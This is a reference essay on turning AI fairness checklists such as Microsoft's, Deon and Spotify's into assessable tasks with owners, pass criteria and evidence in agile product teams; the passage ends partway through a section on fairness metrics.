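# Turning AI fairness checklists into assessable practice in product teams

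## What fairness checklists ask, and what makes an item assessable

An AI fairness checklist is a list of questions, prompts and instructions for the people who design, build and run an AI system. It is meant to make them look for ways the system could treat some groups worse than others, and reduce those effects before and after release. Many of the early lists date from 2018 and 2019. By then, companies, governments and research bodies had published dozens of statements of ethical principles for AI, but software developers had trouble applying them in their work.

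The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues, which Microsoft published in 2020, begins while a team is still deciding what to build. Item 1.1.b reads: "Scrutinize resulting system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups". According to the notes under the item, the team should consider several types of harm and the tradeoffs between benefits and harms for different groups.

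A team could truthfully report that it has done this after spending two afternoons on the question with people from the groups concerned, or four minutes at the end of a planning meeting. The wording doesn't specify who must do the scrutinizing or how much of it is enough. The work also doesn't have to leave a record. The next item, 1.1.c, calls for a written explanation only where the team could not remove a harm, so a team that looked hard and found nothing may have no more documentation than a team that never looked. The checklist's preamble urges teams to document their processes and considerations, but only as general advice.

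### Five kinds of harm, six stages

A fairness-related harm is one that falls unequally on groups of people. Madaio and colleagues sort these harms into five kinds. A system can allocate opportunities, resources or information unfairly, give some people a worse quality of service than others, reinforce stereotypes, or denigrate people by being derogatory or offensive. It can also over- or underrepresent a group, or treat its members as if they did not exist.

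The scheme of five kinds of harm is older than the checklist. *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice*, a conference tutorial by Holstein, Wallach and colleagues (2019), took it partly from a 2017 talk by the researcher Kate Crawford. Crawford separated harms of allocation, which withhold opportunities or resources, from harms of representation, which reinforce the subordination of a group. The tutorial's examples show how much the five kinds overlap. A hiring system that ranks women below men for technical jobs falls under four of them. A photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas falls under two, as does an image search for "CEO" that returns only white men on its first page.

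Poor service can be much harder to notice. *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias* (Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer, 2018) described voice interfaces that turn dialect into Standard American English. When a listener asks for the track "You Da Baddest", the software searches for "You're the baddest" and may not find the track. The listener gets worse service, and presumably so does the musician.

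Some of these harms are easier to check for than others. A team can count whom a hiring system ranks highly, or compare how often a voice interface fails with different accents. Stereotyping and denigration depend on what a picture or phrase means to the people it depicts, which an error rate does not measure. A team working on item 1.1.b also has to decide which groups to consider before it can scrutinize anything, and that choice is difficult. According to the checklist's preamble, the most relevant groups often depend on the context and may not be the ones that discrimination law protects, and a team that examines race, gender and age one at a time can miss harm to people who belong to several groups at once. In Holstein and colleagues' survey of 267 practitioners, 62% said that help in identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful.

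The checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to after release. For each stage, Madaio and colleagues suggest pause points, which are moments when a team already stops to review its work.

| Stage | Suggested pause points | A sample item, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Envisioning meetings, pre-mortems, greenlighting meetings | Escalate potential harms from sensitive or adversarial uses to leadership (1.3) |
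| Define | Spec, game plan and design reviews | Define fairness criteria and the acceptable deviation from them (2.3.a) |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Document what the datasets contain and where they fall short (3.1.b) |
| Build | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews, ship reviews, ship rooms | Test with diverse users and break the results down by group (4.4.1) |
| Launch | Ship review before launch, code reviews | Establish how to decide on a rollback or shutdown (5.3.a) |
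| Evolve | Regular product reviews, code reviews | Monitor the fairness criteria for deviation from expectations (6.2.a) |

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that the product has already failed and asks why. Ship reviews and ship rooms are meetings about whether a product is ready for release.

Most of the items follow one pattern. The team makes something, such as a product vision, a dataset or a prototype, and scrutinizes it for harms. It asks affected groups, subject experts and colleagues for their concerns, then revises what it made. If revision cannot remove a harm, the team documents why and considers abandoning development.

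Item 2.3.a comes closest to setting a standard. Under it, the team chooses how to judge fairness, such as by using a metric and a test dataset or by walking stakeholders through the system. The team also considers who will do the judging and how much deviation to accept. It tests the system against these criteria in the prototype and build stages, and monitors them after release. Each team therefore sets its own thresholds. Under item 3.4.a, the team carries out user testing even if the prototype meets every criterion, because the criteria may not cover a harm that nobody anticipated.

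### How practitioners shaped the list

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) describe how they developed their checklist in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They knew that airline pilots had misused checklists introduced from outside, with catastrophic results, and that surgeons had at first refused to use them. So they designed theirs with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, whose work covered 37 products, services or consulting engagements. Fifteen were product or program managers and thirteen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The rest were designers, software engineers, researchers, consultants and content editors.

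The researchers began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each to learn how people currently found and dealt with fairness problems, and what they did and did not want from a checklist. They showed interviewees a surgical checklist but no AI fairness checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a first version of the fairness checklist from existing lists and earlier research, with six to fourteen items per stage.

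Thirty-eight people then took part in two rounds of 90-minute workshops. In the first round (8 workshops, 19 people), participants put notes on items they wanted to change, add or remove, and coloured dots on those their own team would find especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of companies using it, some well and some badly. In the second round (19 workshops, 21 people), participants marked up the new version, reacted to the storyboards and sketched their own ideal scenario. The researchers then revised the list once more to produce the published version.

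These practitioners described fairness work that depended heavily on chance. One said that the team had no process or tool for it, but that occasionally "one of us engineers will just spot an issue". Others described problems that came to light because two colleagues sat near each other. Much of the work depended on individuals who cared, and this was hard on them. One participant explained that there was no checkpoint at which anybody was supposed to speak up, so raising a concern meant being "this annoying squeaky wheel". A designer remembered senior staff telling a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not to worry about their careers, which is hard advice for junior staff to follow. Pressure to work fast was also a problem. "I get paid to go fast," said an engineer whose competitors released something every week.

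This is why many participants wanted a formal process. One product manager said that when a team has more priorities than time, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". An official item would also let a junior employee raise a problem without seeming to be a troublemaker. Some participants had seen a formal process change how teams handled accessibility (making products usable by disabled people). Teams that once released products despite accessibility problems now delayed the release.

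Participants also insisted that the items fit the way they already worked. The researchers therefore collected pause points from the people who would use them and arranged the list by stage of development, whereas many existing ethics checklists are arranged by principle. Items on outside input and on monitoring fairness after release still fitted badly. Most participants expected trouble getting input from affected groups because they lacked the resources and sometimes the research methods. Product teams that tracked speed, revenue and user adoption after release generally did not track fairness, even where they had tested for it beforehand. Madaio and colleagues kept both kinds of item, and included a request for outside input at several stages to help teams push their organisations to change.

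The main worry among participants was box-ticking. One data scientist expected highly procedural processes to produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another recalled that people had ticked off every item on security checklists and thought they were safe, "and they were not good." A product manager said that any item based on meeting a certain number would be easy to game "without making things more fair". But participants' views differed. One imagined a vice president receiving a quarterly list with each product manager marked green, yellow or red on fairness. Another said of their own company, "If you establish a process, people will optimize for it". The speaker meant this as encouragement, but it also supports the worry about gaming.

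The study shows what practitioners said they would want. Nobody in it had used the finished list on a product, and Madaio and colleagues named pilot studies with teams as their next step. They found participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably favours people who already care about fairness. The checklist may be harder to put into practice in teams without such people. In interviews for *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), seven participants said that machine learning practitioners often have no incentive to hold the discussions that checklists call for. A data scientist at a consulting company said, "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it."

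### Why the items are prompts

The checklist contains no fixed criteria or numerical targets, though some participants had feared it would before they saw it. Madaio and colleagues chose verbs such as "scrutinize" and left teams to define their own criteria, to prompt conversations that might not otherwise happen. Apart from the fear of gaming, they avoided fixed criteria because people disagree about what fairness is, and because it takes different forms in a chatbot, a search engine and a program that marks essays. There may be no agreed set of technical steps for one engineer to carry out and tick off, and a single threshold would suit few of these products.

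For the same reason, Madaio and colleagues chose to imitate the checklists used in structural engineering rather than those used in cockpits. A cockpit checklist is mostly a memory aid for a crew that already knows the right actions but might forget one. A structural engineering checklist makes sure that the parties to a project have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have written down beforehand. Madaio and colleagues judged AI to be closer to structural engineering because its harms are diffuse and no simple technical action is sure to remove them.

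The fairness checklist drew on lessons from aviation. After a series of airline crashes in the 1980s involving misused checklists, researchers studied why crews went wrong and concluded that the checklist was only the "outer shell" of the problem. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several together, and missed critical actions. The researchers recommended that a checklist fit the organisation using it, agree with its other procedures and stay open to changes. They also recommended a fixed way of carrying it out, such as having the co-pilot read out each item and the pilot confirm it. The fairness checklist follows the advice on fit and adaptation, but it doesn't give two people set roles for settling whether an item is done.

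One weakness of using structural engineering checklists as a model is that, as Madaio and colleagues acknowledge, there is little research on whether they work, and most of it uses simulations. Checklists in aviation and medicine have been studied extensively. The project page for Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* credits all three fields with "well-documented success", but their paper doesn't support so strong a claim for structural engineering.

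Still, the engineering model allows more outside checking than it first appears to. A third party can establish whether the right people met, when they met and which risks they discussed, though outsiders cannot easily judge how good the discussion was.

### Yes/no lists, Deon and Spotify's list

Most of the ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues reviewed consist of yes/no questions. A typical one is whether a company currently has a process for classifying and assessing the risks of its product. They object that this format makes a complicated decision look like simple compliance. A more important defect for this report is that an outsider may learn very little from a yes/no answer.

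Deon, a small command-line program from the data science organisation DrivenData, adds an ethics checklist to a project's files, by default as ETHICS.md. The list in DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* has 21 questions in five sections, from data collection to deployment. Question D.2 begins "Have we tested model results for fairness with respect to different affected groups" and gives unequal error rates as an example. Running such a test is a far more definite task than scrutinizing a vision. But a team that found twice as many errors for one group as for another and released the model anyway could truthfully answer yes, because the question covers only whether the test was done. Question E.3, on whether there is a way to turn off or roll back the model, is easier to verify because a doubtful colleague can ask to see it done.

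DrivenData says its items are "meant to provoke discussion among good-faith actors", and does not present the list as a compliance test either. Teams may delete questions or mark them as not applicable. The aim is for teams to have the discussion even when they are in a hurry, and to write down what they decide.

Spotify's in-house checklist came out of conversations between the company's researchers and product teams. Madaio and colleagues single it out as a rare checklist that practitioners helped design. Each row described one category of bias in the data, in the algorithm and the team's decisions, or in the outcomes. The user judged how that bias might affect the product, how urgent it was and what might be done about it. The questions included who would not take part in the product at all, and whether gaps in the team's experience would stop it from recognising "obvious" problems.

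Filling in the checklist was of limited help to teams. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues reported that a search for possible biases turns up so many that a team cannot easily tell which to tackle first, and that the biases may compound one another. The checklist could not set these priorities, which depended on the severity of a harm, how widespread the bias was and business goals. In a tutorial a year later, Holstein and colleagues reported that the list needed to be simplified repeatedly, and that a tool that teaches people about bias is not necessarily one they can use every day. They also reported that it matters just as much who owns the data, the model or the product, because those people can fix problems or cause them.

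*Translation, Tracks and Data* (2019) pairs Spotify's checklist with dashboards that measure outcomes at scale. The company later moved to internal reviews of whole systems. *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* reports that Spotify assessed more than a hundred systems in under a year, that product owners put the resulting work on their roadmaps, and that product teams had formally appointed partners. Spotify lists better recommendations and search among the results but gives no figures. The changes are still informative, because over the years Spotify mostly added measurement and named responsibility, which its first list lacked.

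### Where an item would have to live

Many software teams use Scrum, and its terms recur in studies of how checklists work in practice. Scrum Guides (2020) describe a small team, typically of ten people or fewer, that works in sprints, which are fixed periods of a month or less. The product backlog is an ordered list of everything the product still needs, and one person, the product owner, is accountable for the order. At the end of a sprint, the team shows its results to stakeholders in a sprint review, then holds a retrospective on how the work went and what to improve. The Definition of Done is the agreed quality standard for finished work. The team may not release work that falls short of this standard, or even show it at the review, and must return it to the backlog.

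A sprint review is a natural point to pause and consider a fairness item, but it doesn't hold work back, since a team may release finished work before the review. An item in the Definition of Done does. An item that appears in neither the backlog nor the Definition of Done depends on goodwill, which is limited. Garcia-Gathright and colleagues found that time for measuring and correcting bias competes with a roadmap already full of new features and maintenance. They also warned that teams used to delivering a minimal version first may never build the better one.

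### A working test

In the rest of this reference, an assessable item is one for which someone outside the team can find a task, an owner, a pass criterion and evidence. The task must be stated clearly enough that an outsider would recognise it when it happened. The owner is the named person responsible for getting it done. The pass criterion, which may be a number or a procedure, determines when the item counts as done. The evidence is a record that someone else can check. The table applies this test to items as their makers wrote them, before any team has adapted them.

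| Item | Task | Owner | Pass criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 1.1.b, scrutinize the vision | Loosely stated | None | None | None, unless a harm remains |
| Microsoft 3.1.b, document the datasets | Stated | None | None | The document itself |
| Microsoft 3.3.a, assess fairness criteria | Stated | None | The team's own, from 2.3.a | An explanation, if the system fails and revision cannot fix it |
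| Deon D.2, test across groups | Stated | None | None | The answer in the project file |
| Spotify, one row of the list | Stated | None | None | The completed row |

The owner column is empty in every row. This is partly unavoidable, because a general list cannot name people at each company that might use it. Almost no items have pass criteria either, and the Microsoft list leaves them out deliberately.

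The test was devised for this reference, and none of these lists was written to meet it. Madaio and colleagues state above their first item that the items are "intended to prompt discussion and reflection", and that a team can undertake most of them in several ways and to varying degrees. Item 1.1.b therefore serves its purpose if a team discusses in depth whom its product might hurt, even if nobody takes notes. A meeting with an owner, an agenda and signed minutes could meet all four conditions without identifying anyone the product might hurt.

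## Adapting a general checklist to a team's work

Before a team can give a checklist item an owner or a pass criterion, it has to decide what the item means for its own product. General checklists leave this to their users. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, observe that the makers of such resources often document in great detail how to use them, but tell teams to customise them without saying how to do it or who should. They include their own Microsoft checklist in this criticism, because its preamble contains the same advice.

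Their study is the most direct evidence on how practitioners would adapt a fairness checklist, a process the researchers call contextualisation. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. The group included data scientists, product managers, a designer, a policy adviser and people who advise clients on AI projects. Each participant described a recent project, then read the Microsoft checklist and customised it for their own work while thinking aloud. Participants also drew storyboards of how their team had adapted or would adapt a checklist, and commented on one another's drawings.

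Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before. A fourth had used another checklist, Deon, and two had used checklists unrelated to responsible AI, for sales and system design. Much of what participants said about adaptation was therefore prediction. Nobody observed a team adapting the list over the course of a project. Most participants also worked for large technology companies.

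### Choosing, changing and dropping items

The clearest account of real practice came from the Deon user, who managed data scientists at a consultancy working in health. The team started with the general list and added concerns from its own field, such as not sharing patient information that US law protects. It did this in one session of a half-day kickoff meeting or in a separate meeting.

Other participants wanted to change the structure of the Microsoft list. One product manager asked, "is there a way to bypass certain stages if they're not relevant to you?" A policy adviser wanted to group the items by theme instead of by the six stages, with fairness testing in one module and affected groups in another. Madaio and colleagues point out that teams building on a large pretrained model may not be able to work through the list in order, so they must decide which items they can do, which don't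 apply and which belong to another team. For example, a team that rents a language model cannot scrutinize the plan for a training dataset that another company collected years ago.

A team can drop an item because it is irrelevant, but also because it is awkward or expensive, and the shortened list doesn't show which. The simplest remedy is to keep a separate record of dropped items, with a reason for each, so that someone outside the team can question them.

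When a team reuses an adapted list, it can carry gaps into the new product. Madaio and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which a team took a Data Card, a template for documenting a dataset, that it had used for one dataset and modified it for a second that it believed to be similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, and the modified version lacked them too. Starting each new product from the general list is safer, even if it means repeating some work.

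Participants mostly expected a project, program or product manager to adapt the checklist, since these managers already handled other compliance work. The manager would ask the data scientists which parts applied. Far fewer participants mentioned involving outsiders. One data scientist in health wanted to include clinicians, nurses and "the person who has to do the billing in the end". Without such people, a team may drop an item about a harm that none of its members would recognise.

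### Attaching items to existing work

The co-design study collected pause points from practitioners but did not explain how a team should build checklist items into them. In the later interviews, the policy adviser suggested adding fairness to existing reviews, such as privacy review, and making the result look "minimally different" from what the company already required. The adviser's reason was "review fatigue". Fairness and privacy also overlap.

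A privacy review has the advantage that teams already have to go through it. But Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could become just a part of privacy, and that departments may dispute who is in charge of it. The two aims can also conflict. Privacy reviewers generally want a team to collect as little personal data as possible, but a team must know people's race or gender to compare error rates across those groups. A reviewer who handles both with a form designed for privacy may favor privacy over the fairness test.

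Several participants wanted the checklist inside the software they used to plan, test and release their products. An architect who advised other companies said that clients liked templates they could attach to a method they already followed. But many organisations use proprietary tools that don't easily accept additions, so participants expected to build their own workarounds.

Madaio and colleagues' deeper objection to this plan is that development tools often suit tasks that someone can define precisely and complete once, but much fairness work needs repeating. Suppose a team compares a speech recogniser's errors across accents and closes the ticket. If it retrains the model three months later, the ticket stays closed although the result is out of date. This kind of item may fit better in the Definition of Done, because that applies to each new piece of finished work. Consulting affected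 groups would fit poorly there, because no team can do it afresh for every small change.

### Turning an item into a task

Some items are hard to turn into tasks. The policy adviser loved the one about considering who the system will give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to respond, "What's something actionable?" This was one person's prediction, and the study did not test whether a team could answer the question. The adviser also thought the mental effort of translating high-level items would surprise teams.

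For example, suppose a retailer is building software that writes staff rosters. Before the design review, the product manager lists every decision about working hours that the software would take over from shop staff. The manager then shows the list to shift workers at two shops and records which decisions they want to keep or be able to overturn. An outsider could check whether this happened. But the task covers only power over working hours, while the original checklist item would also cover, for instance, whether the data the software collects would help the company in a pay dispute.

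*Making Ethics Practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard form for such translations, the ethical user story. A user story briefly describes something a product should do, from the point of view of a person who wants it: "As a [role], I want to [goal], so that [reason]." Software teams commonly keep these stories in their backlog, with acceptance criteria that determine when a story is finished. An ethical user story also has a field called the ethical reference, which identifies the guideline or principle behind the story. The paper's worked example comes from a project on AI for ports.

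| Field | Entry, shortened |
|---|---|
| Role | A concerned passenger |
| Goal | To make sure the system does not store the passenger's data unnecessarily |
| Reason | So that nobody can misuse or steal the data |
| Acceptance criteria | Data collection and storage follow EU data protection law; the team anonymises or destroys identifying data within the legal time limit |
| Ethical reference | ECCOLA card 7, Privacy and Data |

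ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards on AI ethics, grouped into eight themes. Card 7, for example, explains why privacy matters and lists questions for the team, such as whether the system uses personal data and why. *ECCOLA* (2020), which introduced the deck, describes a team choosing the cards relevant to each round of development. The cards are meant to give product owners user stories, prompt discussion in teams, and make developers who work alone more aware of ethical issues.

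An ethical user story is much closer to an assessable item than a checklist prompt is, because it has a task and a pass criterion, and an outsider can trace it to its source. The template has room for a priority, a date and a time estimate, but no field for the person responsible or for evidence that the team met the criteria. The example is fairly easy, since data protection law supplies most of its pass criterion. A story about stereotyping in generated pictures would have no such law to draw on.

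Halme and colleagues developed the method in three phases, using 689 user stories. In the first phase, 15 student teams wrote 298 stories for a real client over six weeks. Nine of the teams had ECCOLA cards. The researchers classed 61% of the stories from the ECCOLA teams as centred on people, against 31% from the other teams. Security came up equally often in both groups, although only the ECCOLA teams had a card about it. None of the cards in this experiment dealt with fairness, so its results are weak evidence that cards help teams find fairness-related harms.

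In the second phase, 27 students wrote 137 stories for a hypothetical system, some with ECCOLA and some without. Evaluators judged that 54 of the stories dealt with an ethical issue covered by the deck. Students who recorded their time took 18 minutes per story on average, and ethical stories did not seem to take longer than others. This suggests that the stories take little time to write, but the recorded times do not include implementing them.

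The third phase took place in the port project, which had ten industrial partners. Fifty-one people from industry and academia discussed ECCOLA cards in three workshops and made 367 notes. Eight university researchers then turned the notes into 254 stories over a series of online meetings. Researchers, rather than practitioners, therefore did the translation that the policy adviser had expected teams to find so hard. An earlier account of the project, *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories in SMART terminal* (2021), calls the process "ad hoc". According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), ethical user stories are easy to trace but difficult to scale up for larger projects, and 254 stories is already a lot for three uses of AI.

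Halme and colleagues conclude that the stories are a workable way to turn ethics into requirements. They still want to learn how companies prioritise and implement them, and they acknowledge that no one can tell from the stories alone whether the resulting system is ethical.

### From the EU AI Act to twelve items

Laws need the same kind of translation. The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that provide or use AI systems, and the strictest apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act doesn't specify which of a software team's meetings or documents should cover these duties. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) condenses these duties into 12 items for teams that work in short cycles.

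First, they examined all 113 articles of the Act from a technical, a normative and an organisational angle. Second, they gave each article a traffic-light rating from each angle: high if it creates work for the team itself, medium if it is relevant but creates no direct work, and low if it concerns someone else. They kept every article with at least one high rating. Third, they matched these articles to known difficulties of teams working with AI, such as unclear ownership and poor data governance. Fourth, they grouped the results into five clusters and wrote items small enough to fit into a meeting or document that teams already have.

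In the second phase, the researchers chose medium when they were unsure about a rating, and they wrote items only for articles rated high. A duty could therefore be left off the list because its relevance was unclear. For a law with large fines, it would have been safer to send the doubtful articles to a lawyer.

Eleven practitioners, mostly agile coaches, managers and consultants, rated every item from 1 to 5 for how understandable, relevant and feasible it was. They then gave interviews that averaged half an hour. Half of the items appear here.

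| Subject in the Act | Item, shortened | Suggested place | Median feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Check and document data quality continuously | Definition of Done, backlog refinement | 4 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify, assess and document AI risks repeatedly | Backlog refinement, retrospective | 4 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Review AI outputs regularly under human oversight | Sprint review | 5 |
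| Documentation (Articles 11 and 13) | Make the influence of AI on work products traceable | Definition of Done, decision log | 3 |
| Quality management and monitoring (Articles 17 and 72) | Reflect on regulatory changes | Retrospective | 3 |
| Regulatory sandboxes (Article 57) | Deploy AI systems in a sandbox before productive use | Sandbox protocol | 4 |

Backlog refinement is the work of clarifying upcoming tasks before the team starts on them.

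On all three scales, most items had a median score of 4, and the item on human oversight scored 5. Interviewees generally accepted items that described things they already did, but were less happy with extra documentation. The item on tracing the influence of AI received the survey's only "strongly disagree", from a participant who doubted it was feasible. Another interviewee rejected the retrospective as a place to discuss regulation, because new rules require coordination across the organisation. Teams that already used a Definition of Done and regular reviews expected to add the items gradually, while teams without these practices would have to create them first.

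These ratings are opinions about a list that no team had yet tried. Schrader and colleagues did not have lawyers check its wording, and they advise companies to do so before using the list. Two interviewees noticed that the guideline does not distinguish teams that develop AI from teams that only use AI tools in their work.

None of the 12 items mentions bias, discrimination or groups of people, which is the bigger problem for fairness. Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The guideline turns this article into an item about data quality. A team could complete it by removing duplicate records and filling in missing values, without comparing one group with another.

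Schrader and colleagues' start date for the main high-risk duties, 2 August 2026, is also out of date because the EU postponed those duties that summer. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for standalone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, with their content on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI still took effect on 2 August 2026. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also has the Act taking full effect in 2028. Teams therefore have more time to do this translation properly than the paper implies.

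### Setting priorities and dates

Once an item is in the backlog, the team has to rank it against everything else there. The policy adviser in the 2024 interviews wanted guidance on "what is something that I must do right now" and what could wait. Many participants didn't know how to make such decisions because it was unclear who had the power to make them. Madaio and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the usual business criteria, such as starting with the largest user groups or most profitable markets, may deepen the inequalities a team wants to reduce. A small group that the product serves badly will come last under either criterion.

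*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people rank fairness-related requirements. Twenty-seven pairs of software students each spent about an hour discussing 24 user stories for a fictional bank's AI loan system, and gave every story a priority from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight stories promoted fair treatment, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. In one of the risky stories, a loan officer wanted to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

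Afterwards, the students privately answered a questionnaire about their backgrounds. The researchers compared 13 pairs that had at least one LGBTQIA+ member with 14 that had none.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair stories rated 4, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky stories rated 1, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Sum of these two, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair stories rated 1 or risky stories rated 4 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

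The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. The diverse pairs rejected about one more risky story each, but the other pairs gave high priority to more of the fair stories, and the combined scores differ by less than half a story. Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. They also chose to group the pairs by sexual orientation after collecting the data, because it happened to produce groups of similar size. Other differences between the pairs could easily explain a gap this small.

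A pattern common to both groups is more useful for converting a checklist. On average, the pairs rejected between four and five of the eight risky stories but gave high priority to only about two of the eight fair ones. If working teams behave like these students, they will often reject a discriminatory feature but give low priority to tasks that would make the product fairer. Most converted checklist items are tasks of this kind, so relying on priority alone to get them done is risky. This is an argument for putting the most important ones in the Definition of Done or making them a condition of release.

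Dates matter too, because some items lose their value if a team does them late. Scrutinizing a product's vision is useful while the team can still choose a different one. A team that reaches this item the week before launch can still complete and record it, but will probably change very little.

### What teams learn from adapting, and who owns the result

Participants in the 2024 study also saw benefits in the work of adapting a checklist. The consultancy manager said a team would discuss early in a project whether a model should include race or gender. When somebody objected later, colleagues could remind them of the earlier conclusion that without this information "we don't know what the disparate effect is". The architect said that the main result of checklists that people really follow is awareness, which professionals acquire after using the template a few times. Madaio and colleagues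 describe adaptation as a sensitising process that can give a team a shared language for fairness. They did not measure whether anyone became more aware, but the idea is plausible, and it is a reason to involve the whole team instead of leaving the list to one manager.

This is also a reason to be cautious about automating the work. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) had four language-model agents, one of them acting as an ethics advocate, draft ethics requirements for two products. They compared the drafts with requirements from 30- to 40-minute interviews based on ECCOLA cards. The agents found 7 of the 13 interview requirements for a sign-language app and 7 of the 8 for a fake-review detector. With a single prompt, the same model found 8 of the 13 and 6 of the 8. The agents also suggested 12 relevant requirements for the sign-language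 app that the interview had missed.

Yamani and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models of late 2026 are far stronger and would probably do better, but even a perfect draft would not give the team the discussion that participants in the 2024 study valued. A team could get some of both benefits by holding its own discussion first and then using a model to look for gaps.

Nearly all participants in that study described confusion over who was responsible. "We don't have a clear owner of this," the architect said about creating the checklist template, adding that it might never develop without one. Managers were expected to customise the checklist, but many participants didn't know who would decide whether the team had completed an item sufficiently. Several suggested an approver, though most felt that nobody on their team, or even in their organisation, had enough expertise. One product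 manager wanted a trained adviser to read the documentation and tell the team what it had failed to consider. The same manager didn't know who had the authority to stop a product after a bad result.

The consultancy manager worried about the opposite problem, that if a compliance officer makes every project complete the list, "people just do it as busywork". The manager preferred to give data scientists a tool for starting conversations with decision-makers. This approach depends on the decision-makers listening. The architect reported that client executives cared about fairness, while middle managers wanted the best performance metrics and young data scientists wanted to top the leaderboard.

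The practitioners who assessed the AI Act guideline also rejected delegating compliance solely to a product owner, a Scrum Master (who coaches the team in its method) or a compliance officer. Schrader and colleagues recommend writing responsibilities into a team's agreements and its Definition of Done instead of attaching them to job titles. This could help a team cope when people leave, but a duty shared by everyone easily becomes the gap that the 2024 participants described. A team can still name one person as responsible for each item while sharing the work.

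### How far a list can change

Madaio and colleagues ask, but don't settle, how much a team can adapt a resource before it no longer reflects the processes, or even the values, that its designers intended. They see value in "positive ambiguity", where a deliberately incomplete list makes its users think about what fairness means for their product. They compare this to broad laws, which can give employees a larger role in working out how a company should comply. But people commonly use checklists to standardise work and reduce local discretion, and a team that can change anything can also remove whatever it finds inconvenient.

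The amount of rewriting is a poor guide to whether an adapted item still requires the original check. The roster example replaces every word of the item about power, yet the manager still has to find out who would lose control over something and hear from those people. The guideline item for Article 10 stays close to the subject of data, but a team can complete it without looking for discrimination. Similarly, a team could satisfy the shortened item on sandboxes with an ordinary test server, although a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 is a voluntary scheme in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision.

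A better test is whether completing the adapted item would make a team aware of the harm the original was meant to reveal. For item 1.1.b of the Microsoft checklist, a version that names the groups at risk and has the team consult them would usually pass, while one that asks only for a meeting with minutes would fail.

How a team responds to a harm matters as much as how it measures one. The Microsoft checklist's items on revising or abandoning a harmful product are the hardest to carry out, so a team under pressure has a strong incentive to cut them. A team that keeps the measurements but drops these items departs further from the designers' intentions than one that rewrites the whole list in its own words.

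The ethical reference in Halme and colleagues' template makes such losses easier to find, because a reviewer can compare each task with its source. Any converted checklist would benefit from one, preferably with the full text of the original item. A reference number alone is not enough, since every item in the AI Act guideline cites its article and the guideline still omits the duty to look for bias.

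## Writing a pass criterion for a checklist item

An adapted checklist item can still address the original harm without specifying when the item is done. Under items 2.3.a and 3.3.a of the Microsoft checklist, a team defines its own fairness criteria and then assesses the prototype against them. A team that writes "the system should work well for everyone" has arguably completed the first item, but that criterion is so vague that the prototype can hardly fail the second.

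Formal software requirements can be just as vague. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) quotes one from the research literature that says a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Developers cannot tell from this what to measure. The requirement is also strange because a lender has to look at an applicant's finances.

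To turn such a sentence into a test, a team has to name the harm, the groups, the measure, the data, the largest gap it will accept and the number of people it will test. It also needs a rule for results too uncertain to count as a pass or a fail. The harm comes first because it largely determines the measure.

### Three measures of a gap

All three measures below rely on disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each group of people instead of as one average. In the formulas, A is the group the system serves better and B is the group that may be disadvantaged.

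| Measure | Formula | Value if the groups fare equally |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in error rates | e(B) − e(A), where e = errors in the group ÷ people tested in the group | 0 |
| Ratio of selection rates | s(B) ÷ s(A), where s = people selected from the group ÷ people considered from the group | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | t(A) − t(B), where t = qualified people selected from the group ÷ all qualified people in the group | 0 |

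The difference in error rates suits harms of poor service, such as a voice interface that misunderstands some accents. Equal selection rates (also called statistical or demographic parity) and equal opportunity suit decisions about jobs, loans and other opportunities. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also compares how often the system wrongly selects unqualified people from each group.

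The same system can look unfair on one measure and fair on another. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 60 of 200 men and 36 of 180 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.67, which looks unfair. Suppose also that 80 of the men and 45 of the women are qualified, and that the tool shortlists 48 of the qualified men and 27 of the qualified women. Both rates are 60%, so the equal opportunity difference is zero.

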